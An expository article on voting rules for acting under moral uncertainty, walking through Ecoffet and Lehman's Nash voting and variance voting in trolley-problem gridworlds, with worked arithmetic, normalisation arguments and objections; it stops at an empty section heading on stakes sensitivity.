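# Desirable properties of voting rules for moral uncertainty, tested in trolley-problem gridworlds

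## Moral uncertainty, incomparable theories and the trolley gridworlds

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which basic moral principles are correct, rather than about the facts. A person who knows exactly what each option would cause can still be unsure which is right, because she does not know how much a duty not to kill weighs against the lives a killing would save. Philosophers have long asked what such a person ought to do, and they have worked on the question much more steadily since Ted Lockhart's book on the subject appeared in 2000. A few machine-learning researchers have since taken it up, because an artificial agent whose actions matter morally needs an explicit procedure for acting under moral uncertainty.

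The usual example is the trolley problem, from a 1967 paper by Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one. Under utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, so the trolley should be diverted. Under deontological theories, whether an action is right depends on whether it follows certain rules. Many of these theories treat causing a harm as worse than failing to prevent one, so a deontologist may well refuse to divert the trolley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an agent in a similar case who divides her belief evenly between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. She needs a rule for choosing one action when the two theories conflict, which more facts about the tracks would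 not give her.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that people need a method for deciding under moral uncertainty, because they hold that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth and not on her beliefs about it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give a counterexample in *Moral Uncertainty*. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she is not sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so it seems clear that in some sense she should order it, even if eating foie gras is in fact permissible. Anyone who agrees accepts that moral beliefs affect what a person should do, and then has to explain how.

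The dinner is easy because no theory gives a reason against choosing the risotto. The trolley problem is harder, and the choice of rule matters there. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built several trolley problems as small simulated worlds, trained agents under two rules for combining moral theories, and examined which properties each rule had. Both rules respond to a defect in the most obvious rule, which simple arithmetic can show.

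### Credence, choiceworthiness and their weighted sum

An agent's credence in a moral theory is the probability it assigns to that theory being right. Its credences across the theories it considers sum to one. In Ecoffet and Lehman's set-up, the designer fixes the credences in advance, based on their own beliefs or a survey of the people affected, and the agent does not revise them.

Choiceworthiness is how good an action is according to one theory, written as a number. Saying that a theory "prefers" an action means only that the action has the higher number. Some theories don't rate actions numerically. Kantian ethics, for example, sorts actions into those that satisfy the categorical imperative and those that violate it, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it does not imply that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Ecoffet and Lehman set such theories aside and assume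 that every theory assigns each action a number.

MacAskill and colleagues work mostly with theories that measure choiceworthiness on an interval scale, like temperature, where the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. If a function CW represents such a theory, so does k·CW + c, for any constant c and any positive k. This rescaling changes the numbers, as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does, but it preserves the ratios between differences. If one action beats a second by twice as much as the second beats a third, that remains true after any rescaling.

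The obvious rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. Write Cᵢ for the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(a) for the choiceworthiness of action a according to that theory. MEC recommends the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ · Wᵢ(a),

that is, the credence-weighted sum. Lehman and Ecoffet, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, the slides of their talk on the work, give a small case in which doing nothing scores −5 for utilitarianism and 0 for deontology, with credences of 80% and 20%. The sum for doing nothing is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4. Suppose that diverting the trolley scores −1 on both theories. Its sum is −1, and MEC diverts.

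The case for MEC rests largely on an analogy with ordinary risk. When people are unsure about facts, the standard advice is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. They imagine Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is empirical, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which does seem absurd. But their argument covers only cases where choiceworthiness is comparable across theories, and the trolley problem may not be one of them.

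### What happens when one theory's numbers grow tenfold

Ecoffet and Lehman use the classic trolley problem to illustrate the difficulty, with X people on the main track and one on the side track. For utilitarianism, the choiceworthiness of an outcome is minus the number of people harmed, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. For deontology, it depends roughly on how far the agent caused the harm that occurred, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. They then add a "boosted" deontology, which assigns −10 to switching and 0 to doing nothing. This multiplies the original deontological values by ten, so it ranks all options, and all gambles over options, the same way.

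Let p be the credence in utilitarianism and 1 − p the credence in deontology. With the original numbers, the expected choiceworthiness is −p − (1 − p) = −1 for switching and −pX for doing nothing, so MEC switches when p is greater than 1/X. With the boosted numbers, the value for switching becomes −p − 10(1 − p) = 9p − 10, so MEC switches only when p is greater than 10/(X + 9). For ten people on the track, the first threshold is 0.10 and the second is about 0.53. An agent with 30% credence in utilitarianism would therefore save the ten with the original numbers but not with the boosted ones.

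The factor of ten is arbitrary. Multiplying the original deontological numbers by any positive k changes the threshold to k/(k + X − 1), which approaches 1 as k grows and 0 as k shrinks. For a given X greater than 1, the choice of unit can therefore put the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. (Adding a constant has no effect, since it raises the sum for both actions equally.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise explains that MEC's verdict depends on whether four net deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than breaking the rule against killing is according to deontology. In the case of five against one, the answer flips at k = 4 if credence is evenly divided, and at k = 16 if credence in utilitarianism is 80%. A high credence thus gives some protection against a badly chosen unit, but a large enough k still changes the answer.

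A defender of MEC could reply that the boosted theory may really be a different theory, one on which causing harm matters ten times as much, and that MEC ought then to treat it differently. Some philosophers hold that the verdicts of every moral theory fall on a single scale of choiceworthiness. But it is hard to say what the tenfold difference would consist in, or what could be evidence for one version over the other, since the two agree about every choice anyone could face. Ecoffet and Lehman hold that there is no fact of the matter about how the units of these two versions compare. The test counts against MEC only if that premise is true. They acknowledge this towards the end of their paper, where they call the premise a key assumption and sketch the alternative, which is to ask people for values directly or to infer a common scale from their judgments about what is right in particular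 cases.

### Incomparable theories and proportional say

Two theories are incomparable here when there is no known way to convert between their units of choiceworthiness. Some pairs can be compared. For example, someone unsure whether only welfare matters or beauty matters too can naturally give a unit of welfare the same value on both views, which settles how to convert between them. Utilitarianism and a theory of strict duties have no obvious overlap of this kind. The assumption that theories are incomparable therefore seems to deserve considerable confidence when they are very different, but little when they are closely related.

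Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use MEC only for comparable theories. Following MacAskill's earlier work, they suggest first using it to merge all the theories that are comparable with one another into a single "virtual" theory, then looking for a way to resolve disagreements between the incomparable ones that remain.

Philosophers disagree about how to handle incomparable theories. Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden conclude that weighing theories against one another is hopeless, so one must either follow a single theory or ignore one's moral uncertainty altogether. The other response is to ask how much influence each theory should have, instead of how much it has at stake in absolute terms. Elections work this way. Nobody can measure whether one citizen's preference is stronger than another's, and each citizen usually gets an equal vote. If moral theories are in the same position, choosing under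 moral uncertainty becomes a problem of designing a voting system in which the theories are the voters and each one's vote is weighted by our credence in it.

Ecoffet and Lehman call the guiding idea the principle of proportional say: a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its numbers. Boosted deontology should get no more of a say than the original. They also give a version that they describe as partially formalised. Think of a theory's credence as the fraction of an imaginary electorate that supports it. Each theory receives the same voting budget and pays for votes on the same terms, and the agent then multiplies its votes by its credence. If Vᵢ(a) is the vote of theory i for action a, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

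Σᵢ Cᵢ · Vᵢ(a).

This has the same form as MEC, with votes in place of raw choiceworthiness, but it still needs a rule for converting choiceworthiness into votes. The principle does not determine that rule, since "influence" can mean several things. Nash voting treats the theories as players that allocate their budgets strategically, while variance voting divides each theory's choiceworthiness values by their standard deviation.

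### From single choices to sequences of moves

Philosophers usually describe moral uncertainty as a single choice among a few options, each with stated consequences. But an agent moving about in a world makes many small choices, such as stepping to the left, and most of them matter morally only because of where they lead. Ecoffet and Lehman handle this with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

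At each moment the world is in some state s, which includes everything about the situation that the agent takes into account. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single function assigns a reward to each step. Here each theory i has its own function, Wᵢ(s, a, s′), which gives the choiceworthiness of that step according to the theory. There is still only one agent, so the theories have to share one policy.

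To judge a step by where it leads, one needs its Q-value. For theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total choiceworthiness that the theory can expect over the rest of the episode if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the shared policy from then on:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · Wᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], starting from s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

E is the average over any chance involved, and γ is a discount factor that can make later steps count for less. Because the episodes are short, Ecoffet and Lehman set γ to 1 throughout, which makes the Q-value a plain expected sum.

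One of the trolley problems shows why the shared policy matters. The agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, but must first lie to the guard protecting him. Under utilitarianism, the lie scores 0, the push −1 and letting the trolley run −X. Under deontology, they score −0.5, −4 and 0. The value of lying under each theory depends on what the policy does next. With X = 10, if the policy goes on to push the man, the totals are −1 for utilitarianism and −4.5 for deontology. If it lets the trolley run after lying, they are −10 and −0.5.

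The textbook method, Q-learning, assumes that the next action will be the one that is best for the learner. Applied to each theory separately, it values the lie at −1 for utilitarianism and −0.5 for deontology, but no single next action could produce both values. Researchers on multi-agent learning call this the illusion of control. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents this way, the agents often lied to the guard and then left the man alone, which is no better than doing nothing under utilitarianism and worse under deontology. Ecoffet and Lehman then computed each theory's Q-values from what the shared policy would actually do next, and the pointless lie disappeared except in rare cases, which they attributed to imperfect training.

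### The four layouts

A gridworld is a small board of tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time, up, down, left or right. If it walks into the edge, it stays where it is. In these gridworlds, a trolley rolls along a track towards X people. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits whoever is there. Some boards also contain the large man, the guard, or a button that sets off a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. The agent observes the contents of every tile, the value of X and the credences.

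Ecoffet and Lehman use four layouts, with the following choiceworthiness for each event.

| Layout | Event | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch: trolley hits 1 bystander | −1 | −1 |
| | Nothing: trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Switch: trolley hits 2 bystanders | −2 | −1 |
| | Nothing: trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Guard | Lie to the guard | 0 | −0.5 |
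| | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Nothing: trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Switch: trolley hits 1 bystander | −1 | −1 |
| | Nothing: trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| | Press the doomsday button | −300 | −10 |

X appears only in the utilitarian column, so putting more people on the main track raises the stakes for utilitarianism but not for deontology. This makes the classic layout convenient for testing whether a voting rule responds to stakes. Under deontology as written here, switching scores −1 whether the trolley hits one bystander or two.

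In the double layout, when X exceeds 2, the two theories rank the three options in opposite orders. Switching comes second for both, so it is the natural compromise, and the layout tests whether a voting rule selects it. The doomsday layout is the classic one plus a button that both theories rank last by a wide margin. Presumably, adding this button should not affect the choice between the other two options.

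### Reading a decision-boundary plot

Ecoffet and Lehman report their results mainly as two-dimensional plots, with credence on one axis and X on the other. Two axes are enough because, with only two theories, the credence in one fixes the credence in the other. X runs from 1 to 10 and need not be a whole number. For each plot, they took 300 credences and 300 values of X and ran the trained policy deterministically for one episode per combination, 90,000 in all. The colour of each point shows what the agent did, and the line where the colour changes is the decision boundary.

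In the classic layout with the original deontological numbers, MEC's boundary is the curve p = 1/X, and the agent switches everywhere above it. At X = 1 the boundary is at a utilitarian credence of 1, because utilitarianism is then indifferent and any credence in deontology decides the outcome. The boundary falls to 0.5 for two people, 0.2 for five and 0.1 for ten. With the boosted numbers, it starts from the same point but falls much more slowly, to 0.91, 0.71 and 0.53 for the same numbers of people. The cases between the two curves are those in which the arbitrary choice of unit decides who is hit. Variance voting has the same boundary for both versions of deontology.

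A boundary that slopes like these means that the agent needs less credence in utilitarianism as more lives are at risk. If the boundary stays level as X grows, the number of people doesn't affect the agent's choice. The plot for the double layout may have a third colour, marking a band of points where the agent switches, between the region where it pushes the man and the region where it does nothing. The doomsday layout needs two plots side by side, one with the button and one without, to show whether the button moves the line between switching and doing nothing.

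## Nash voting and variance voting, step by step

Nash voting and variance voting are both based on the principle of proportional say. Nash voting lets theories spend their budgets strategically, while variance voting calculates their votes with a formula, so they cannot vote strategically.

### Budgets and votes in Nash voting

In Ecoffet and Lehman's implementation of Nash voting, each theory's voter is a separate neural network. At every time step, the network receives the state of the world, the credences and its own remaining budget, and outputs one number for each available action. The number is a vote for the action if positive and against it if negative. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted vote total.

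Each vote uses up part of the voter's budget, which has to last for the whole episode. Under an absolute cost, a vote of size v uses up |v| of the budget, whether it is for or against. Under a quadratic cost, it uses up v². If a voter's votes would exceed its remaining budget, the system scales them down until they use exactly what remains, and the voter then has no influence until the next episode begins.

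Suppose each voter has a budget of 1 and the agent faces a single choice between switching and doing nothing, with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. Under an absolute cost, the utilitarian voter can put 1 on switching, or 0.5 on switching and −0.5 on doing nothing. Both have the same effect because only the difference between the two options' totals matters. After weighting by credence, the utilitarian votes favour switching by 0.6 and the deontological votes favour doing nothing by 0.4, so the agent switches.

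A quadratic cost favors spreading votes out. Voting 0.71 for switching and −0.71 for doing nothing costs 1 in total and creates a gap of 1.41 between the two options, while a single vote of 1 costs the same and creates a gap of only 1. Spreading votes over several decisions also helps, because half the budget allows a vote of 0.71 under a quadratic cost but only 0.5 under an absolute one.

Both costs have counterparts in real elections. The absolute cost corresponds to cumulative voting, in which each person has a fixed number of votes and can give them all to one candidate or divide them among several. The quadratic cost corresponds to quadratic voting, in which voting for a candidate uses up the square of the number of votes from a fixed budget, so two votes use four times as much as one. Neither system normally allows negative votes. Economists who study the design of voting systems generally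 consider the quadratic cost superior, but Ecoffet and Lehman got much more stable training with the absolute cost and used it for their main results.

How a voter should spend its budget depends on what the other voters do. Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each voter, such that no voter could obtain more choiceworthiness for its theory by changing only its own strategy. Ecoffet and Lehman try to reach an equilibrium by training the networks against one another rather than solving for it directly. They reward each network with the choiceworthiness its own theory assigns to what the agent does. The strategies don't always settle into an equilibrium.

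With a single choice, the equilibrium is for each voter to spend its whole budget on the action its theory prefers, since any budget left over is worthless. If an episode contains several choices, a voter must decide how much to save, often without knowing what is coming. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry, though they did not investigate it, that a voter might gain by steering the agent into situations where another theory has a lot at stake, so that the other theory's voter uses up its budget and can no longer resist.

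### Why credence scales the votes and not the budgets

One could multiply each voter's budget by the credence in its theory and then add up the votes, instead of weighting the votes by credence. Under a quadratic cost, however, this makes the agent's choice depend on how finely the designer divides up the theories.

Ecoffet and Lehman show this with the classic trolley problem, using the same credences of 60% and 40%, a quadratic cost and, for simplicity, only positive votes. If credence scales the budgets, the utilitarian voter has a budget of 0.6 and casts a vote of √0.6, or about 0.77, for switching. The deontological voter has a budget of 0.4 and casts a vote of about 0.63 for doing nothing. The agent switches because the vote for switching is larger.

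Now suppose the designer learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of deontology and splits the 40% equally between them. Both forms still favour doing nothing. Each form's voter has a budget of 0.2 and casts a vote of about 0.45, for a total of 0.89. The utilitarian vote is still 0.77, so the agent now does nothing, even though the designer is as confident as before that switching is right.

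The square root causes this because it gives smaller budgets more votes per unit of budget. Splitting a theory into n equal parts multiplies its total vote by √n, so a four-way split of deontology would raise its total to 1.26. If credence scales the votes instead, each voter can cast a vote of 1 before scaling. The totals are then 0.6 for switching and 0.4 for doing nothing, and splitting deontology into two parts of 0.2 doesn't change them. Under an absolute cost, the problem would not arise whether credence scaled the budgets or the votes, since a budget of 0.4 gives a total vote of 0.4 however one divides it.

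Philosophers call the problem of deciding what counts as one theory and what counts as two "theory individuation". It is serious for moral uncertainty because most ethical theories have many variants, and a designer can always discover that what she took for one theory is really two that disagree in some unusual case. Scaling the votes protects only against splits into theories with the same preferences. If the two deontologies disagree about the choice at hand, the result may change, but their disagreement is a reason for it to change.

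### Computing the votes in variance voting

In elections, people can vote tactically by misreporting their preferences. MacAskill (2014) argues in *Normative Uncertainty* that this isn't a problem under moral uncertainty, because theories aren't agents and can't conceal how they rank the options, and a person who misstated a theory's ranking would only be deceiving herself. Nash voting makes tactical voting possible again by giving each theory an agent to vote on its behalf. For example, utilitarianism's voter may put its entire budget on an action that the theory only slightly favours over another.

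Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting prevents this by computing the votes from Q-values, which give the expected choiceworthiness of each action under each theory. Rescaling a theory's Q-values doesn't change the preferences they represent, so variance voting sets a scale for each theory by subtracting the mean of its Q-values and dividing by their standard deviation.

If k actions are available in state s, the mean for theory i is

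μᵢ(s) = (1/k) Σₐ Qᵢ(s, a).

The variance within that state is the average squared distance of the Q-values from this mean. Variance voting then averages this over the states that the agent encounters when it follows its policy:

σᵢ² = E[ (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))² ], with the average E taken over states s.

In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε).

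ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁶ in the experiments) that prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions in all states. Such a theory's votes are always zero, so it doesn't affect the result.

Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the choice, since it changes every action's total by the same amount. Only dividing by the standard deviation can change it. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the votes stay the same. The boosted deontology of the previous section therefore has no more influence than the original.

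For example, in the classic trolley problem, treated as a single choice, the agent might be equally likely to find two people or ten on the main track. For utilitarianism, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2 or −10. The scores are therefore 0.5 from their mean with two people and 4.5 with ten. The variances are 0.25 and 20.25, which average 10.25, so the standard deviation is about 3.2. For deontology, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0 in both cases, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

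Dividing by these figures gives a utilitarian vote for switching of 0.16 with two people on the track and 1.41 with ten. The deontological vote is −1 in both cases. With credence split evenly, the total for switching is negative with two people, so the agent does nothing, and positive with ten, so it switches.

Philosophers had proposed variance voting for single choices but hadn't said which variance to use when an agent makes a sequence of them. Ecoffet and Lehman measure how much the available actions differ within each state, then average over states, so differences between states don't count. For example, if every available action in a state is terrible by utilitarian standards, that alone doesn't increase the variance. The choice of states and options to average over matters a great deal, as adding a doomsday button will show.

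### Why equal variance might mean equal say

One could divide by quantities other than the standard deviation. Lockhart had proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and its worst as equally bad, which amounts to dividing by the range. The economist Amartya Sen, writing about comparisons between people, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli both found that sort of rule arbitrary, since one could instead equalise the distance from the mean to the worst option, or from the best option to the mean.

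Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reply in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* that one can choose between these rules by asking which gives theories with the same credence an equal say in an agent's decisions.

They show what can go wrong using the example of average utilitarianism, which values well-being per person, and total utilitarianism, which values the sum. If we set the exchange rate by assuming that the two theories agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism will settle nearly every question about population in a world of billions, even for someone who finds average utilitarianism much more plausible. If we instead assume that they agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will settle nearly all of these questions.

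Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives fail on theories that are mirror images of each other. Suppose there are ten options. One theory scores nine of them at 0 and the last at −10, while another scores nine at 0 and the last at 10. It seems clear that these theories should have equal influence. The distance from the mean to the best option is 1 in the first theory and 9 in the second, so equalising this distance would give the first theory nine times the weight of the second. Equalising the distance from the mean to the worst option would do the reverse. Both theories have the same variance, so variance voting gives them equal weight.

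Range normalisation passes this test, but it ignores everything between the best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider someone with 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation gives both theories the same range, so the lie is as wrong under the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under utilitarianism. She would therefore have to tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

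The absolutist theory gains this power by sorting nearly all options into two groups at opposite ends of its scale, whereas the utilitarian theory puts few options near the ends of its scale. Variance normalisation accounts for this. Suppose there are a hundred options, and one theory gives half of them 0 and the other half 1. Its range is twice its standard deviation. Another theory gives 98 of them 0, one of them 1 and one of them −1, so its range is about 14 times its standard deviation. Once the variances are equal, the second theory's range is about seven times the first's, so the theory with two groups no longer dominates ordinary choices.

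These cases rule out some rivals to variance, but not all, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two more formal arguments. The first starts from a uniform theory, on which all options are equally good. Such a theory has no influence on what anyone should do, so one might measure a theory's influence by how far its values are from uniform.

With two options, one can plot a theory as a point whose coordinates are its values for options A and B. The uniform theories all lie on the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal. A theory that assigns −4 to A and 1 to B lies about 3.54 from the nearest point on that line, while a theory that assigns 3 and 4 lies only 0.71 from it. Their standard deviations are 2.5 and 0.5. With n options, the distance is √n times the standard deviation. (Subtracting a theory's mean from each of its values moves the point parallel to the line, and the nearest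 uniform theory is then the one that assigns zero to every option.) Since n is the same for every theory, theories at equal distances have equal variance.

This argument depends on using ordinary Euclidean distance. Under taxicab distance, which adds up the absolute differences along each coordinate, equal distance means an equal average deviation from the median option. If only the largest difference counts, equal distance means an equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right one here, and MacAskill found the taxicab version intuitive too in his thesis.

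The other argument uses voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when nothing is known about how the others will vote. Suppose the agent already ranks the options on some combined scale, and then gains a tiny extra credence p in theory T. This reverses the order of options A and B only if they were within about p·|T(A) − T(B)| of each other. The chance of a reversal is therefore proportional to the difference between the two options according to T. Giving every theory the same chance of changing the decision means equalising the average absolute difference between pairs of options across theories.

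But the size of a theory's gain from the change also matters. Under utilitarianism, preventing a pinprick is worth much less than preventing a million deaths. The gain from reversing A and B is again |T(A) − T(B)|, so the expected gain is proportional to the square of the difference. The average squared difference between pairs of options is twice the variance, so theories with the same variance have the same expected gain. The proof assumes a kind of ignorance about what the agent will face. For example, knowing that one option is available must not reveal anything about which others are.

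Each argument can thus support a different measure if an assumption changes, but variance is the only measure that both can support. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also think that variance follows from the most natural version of each argument. This is a reasonable case for variance over the other statistical methods, but it assumes that theories should have an equal say.

### Two objections

Sepielli doubts that theories should have equal say. It is hard to see how one could be unfair to a theory in the way one can be unfair to a person, and a theory ought to count for little if little is at stake according to it. MacAskill grants that we learn nothing about how theories really compare by giving them equal say. But he replies that when two theories are truly incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake in general, and any other exchange rate would favour one of them without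 a reason. The reply seems right, but the case for variance voting is then only as good as the case that the theories are incomparable.

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) raises a more worrying objection. It argues that rules that avoid comparing units across theories, including variance normalisation, can lead an agent to follow a plan that is worse than some other available plan according to every theory the agent takes seriously. Its simplest case targets My Favourite Theory, the rule of always following the theory with the highest credence.

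An agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. If the argument favours the first theory, the agent will then choose between going up, which is worth 5 according to the first theory and 1 according to the second, and going down, which is worth 4 according to both. If the argument favours the second theory, the choice is the same except that the two theories' values for going up are swapped. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent goes up in both cases. Before the agent reads the argument, always going up has an expected value of 3.4 on either theory, while always going down has a value of 4.

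Variance voting has the same problem if one computes the variance separately for each choice. When there are only two options, dividing by their standard deviation always gives votes of 1 and −1, so the theory with more credence wins. But if one averages the variance over both possible choices, as Ecoffet and Lehman's formula would, the two theories have equal standard deviations. A difference of 3 according to the theory with less credence then outweighs a difference of 1 according to the one with more, and the agent goes down. Gustafsson's simplest case is therefore a reason to average over more than the choice at hand. But averaging may not always avoid the problem, since real theories won't be perfectly symmetrical like the two in this case.

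### Deriving variance voting from Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman have their own argument for variance voting, which connects it to Nash voting. They ask what would happen if Nash voters kept their budgets but had to vote honestly, meaning that their votes had to be a rescaling of their theory's Q-values:

Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − βᵢ(s)) / αᵢ.

The voter can now choose only αᵢ, which scales its votes throughout the episode, and βᵢ(s), which shifts all its votes in a given state by the same amount. An episode lasts n steps, with k actions available at each. Votes have a quadratic cost, and the total budget is nk. The size of the budget doesn't matter because a larger one would scale up everyone's votes equally.

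The voter first chooses βᵢ(s). Shifting all its votes by the same amount has no effect on which action wins, so it should choose whatever shift makes voting cheapest. In each state the cost is

Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − βᵢ(s))² / αᵢ².

A sum of squared distances is smallest when one measures the distances from the mean, so the voter sets βᵢ(s) equal to μᵢ(s).

It then chooses αᵢ. A smaller αᵢ makes its votes larger and gives it more influence, so the voter should shrink αᵢ until it has spent the whole budget. This happens when the costs over all n steps add up to nk, which gives

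αᵢ² = (1/n) Σₛ (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))².

The right-hand side is the variance within each state, averaged over the episode, so αᵢ is the standard deviation σᵢ. Multiplying the votes by credence gives the variance voting formula, apart from the small constant ε.

The derivation answers a question the philosophers had left open, which variance to use in a sequence of choices. But it relies on strong assumptions. It treats the sequence of states as fixed in advance, although votes in the gridworlds affect which states come up. Ecoffet and Lehman themselves describe this as a strong simplification. The derivation also gives each voter a single αᵢ for the whole episode, so a voter can't save its budget for states where the contest is close, even though it could gain by doing so in the real game.

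The derivation depends just as much on the quadratic cost. With an absolute cost, the lowest-cost shift would be to the median, which minimises the sum of absolute distances, and αᵢ would be the average absolute deviation from the median, the same quantity that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues obtain from taxicab distance. Choosing a quadratic cost is much the same as choosing Euclidean distance, so the derivation doesn't independently support variance over its closest rival. Ecoffet and Lehman's main experiments with Nash voting used the absolute cost.

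### Variance-SARSA and the guard trolley problem

Variance voting needs each theory's Q-values, which the agent has to learn. After each step, a learning algorithm moves its estimate of Qᵢ(s, a) towards a target, which consists of the choiceworthiness of the step just taken plus an estimate of everything that will follow. In ordinary Q-learning, the target is

yᵢ = Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ · maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′),

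where taking the maximum means assuming that theory i will get its way at the next step. This is the source of the illusion of control described earlier.

For the guard trolley problem, we again assume ten people on the track and 40% credence in utilitarianism. We simplify the problem to two choices, whether to lie and then whether to push, and give them equal weight in the average variance. Under Q-learning, lying is again worth −1 for utilitarianism and −0.5 for deontology. Not lying is worth −10 for utilitarianism and 0 for deontology.

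The standard deviations are 4.5 for utilitarianism and about 1.43 for deontology. On whether to lie, the utilitarian vote is 1 in favour and the deontological vote is only about 0.18 against. Weighted by credence, the votes are 0.40 in favour and 0.11 against, so the agent lies. On whether to push, the utilitarian vote is again 1 in favour, but the deontological vote is 1.40 against. The weighted votes are 0.40 in favour and 0.84 against, so the agent doesn't push the man, and the trolley still hits ten people despite the lie. In this simplified version, this happens at any credence in utilitarianism between about 15% and 58%.

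Ecoffet and Lehman's solution, which they call Variance-SARSA, replaces the maximum with the action that the agent really takes next:

yᵢ = Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is the shared policy's action in s′.

SARSA is an older algorithm named for what it learns from: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars used a similar method in 2003 for agents that combine several sources of reward.

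At 40% credence in utilitarianism, the agent would not push the man after lying to the guard. With the new target, utilitarianism is therefore indifferent about lying and deontology is against it, so the agent does not lie. At 70% credence, utilitarianism wins the vote at both steps, so the agent lies and pushes the man.

During training, the program draws new credences at the start of each episode. At each step, the agent takes the action that wins the variance vote or, with a probability that falls from 10% to zero over training, a random action. Each theory has one network that estimates its Q-values and another that estimates its average variance. The program adjusts the first network's estimates towards the target above and the second's towards the variance of the Q-values in the current state, so that over many states the second's estimate approaches the average.

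Both networks need the credences as an input because a change in credence can change the agent's later actions, and therefore the value of a current action under each theory and the states the agent visits. Training across many credences also lets a designer who revises her moral views enter new credences without retraining the agent.

If the variances settle, each theory has a fixed weight, its credence divided by its standard deviation. Variance-SARSA is then equivalent to training an ordinary agent on a single reward, the weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness. It therefore maximises expected choiceworthiness, with exchange rates between theories that come from the spread of each theory's values. The variances need not settle, because they depend on the policy and the policy depends on them, but they did in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments.

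Nash voting is also mostly immune to the illusion of control if the cost is absolute. Each voter learns from what the shared agent does later, so the utilitarian voter has no reason to spend its budget on a lie if it will lose the vote on the push. But with a quadratic cost, Ecoffet and Lehman found that some of their agents still lied to the guard and then did nothing, which they attributed to unstable training.

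## Stakes sensitivity

Nash voting and variance voting differ in whether the number of people on the main track affects what the agent does.

### What the property requires

When an agent chooses between two actions, a theory's stake in the choice is the difference between the Q-values it assigns to them. In the classic trolley problem, utilitarianism's stake is X − 1 and deontology's is 1. A voting rule is stakes-sensitive if raising one theory's stake alone lowers the credence that theory needs for its preferred action to win. Ecoffet and Lehman use the term "stakes insensitivity" for the fault where one theory's stake rises and the other's does not, but the first theory's relative influence on the decision does not increase.

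"Everything else" must include the theory's values in other decisions. Multiplying all of utilitarianism's values by ten raises its stake in every decision but leaves its preferences unchanged, whereas raising its stake in a single decision changes them. Suppose the trolley threatens ten people today and two tomorrow, so that utilitarianism's stakes are 9 and 1. The theory then ranks a 20% chance of its preferred outcome today above a guarantee of its preferred outcome tomorrow. If the trolley threatened only three people today, the ranking would reverse. Rescaling can't produce this reversal, and stakes sensitivity concerns only changes in stakes that alter the theory's preferences.

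In the classic layout, a stakes-sensitive boundary should fall as X grows. Ecoffet and Lehman add that if X is very large, even a relatively small credence in utilitarianism should be enough.

### Whether stakes can matter between incomparable theories

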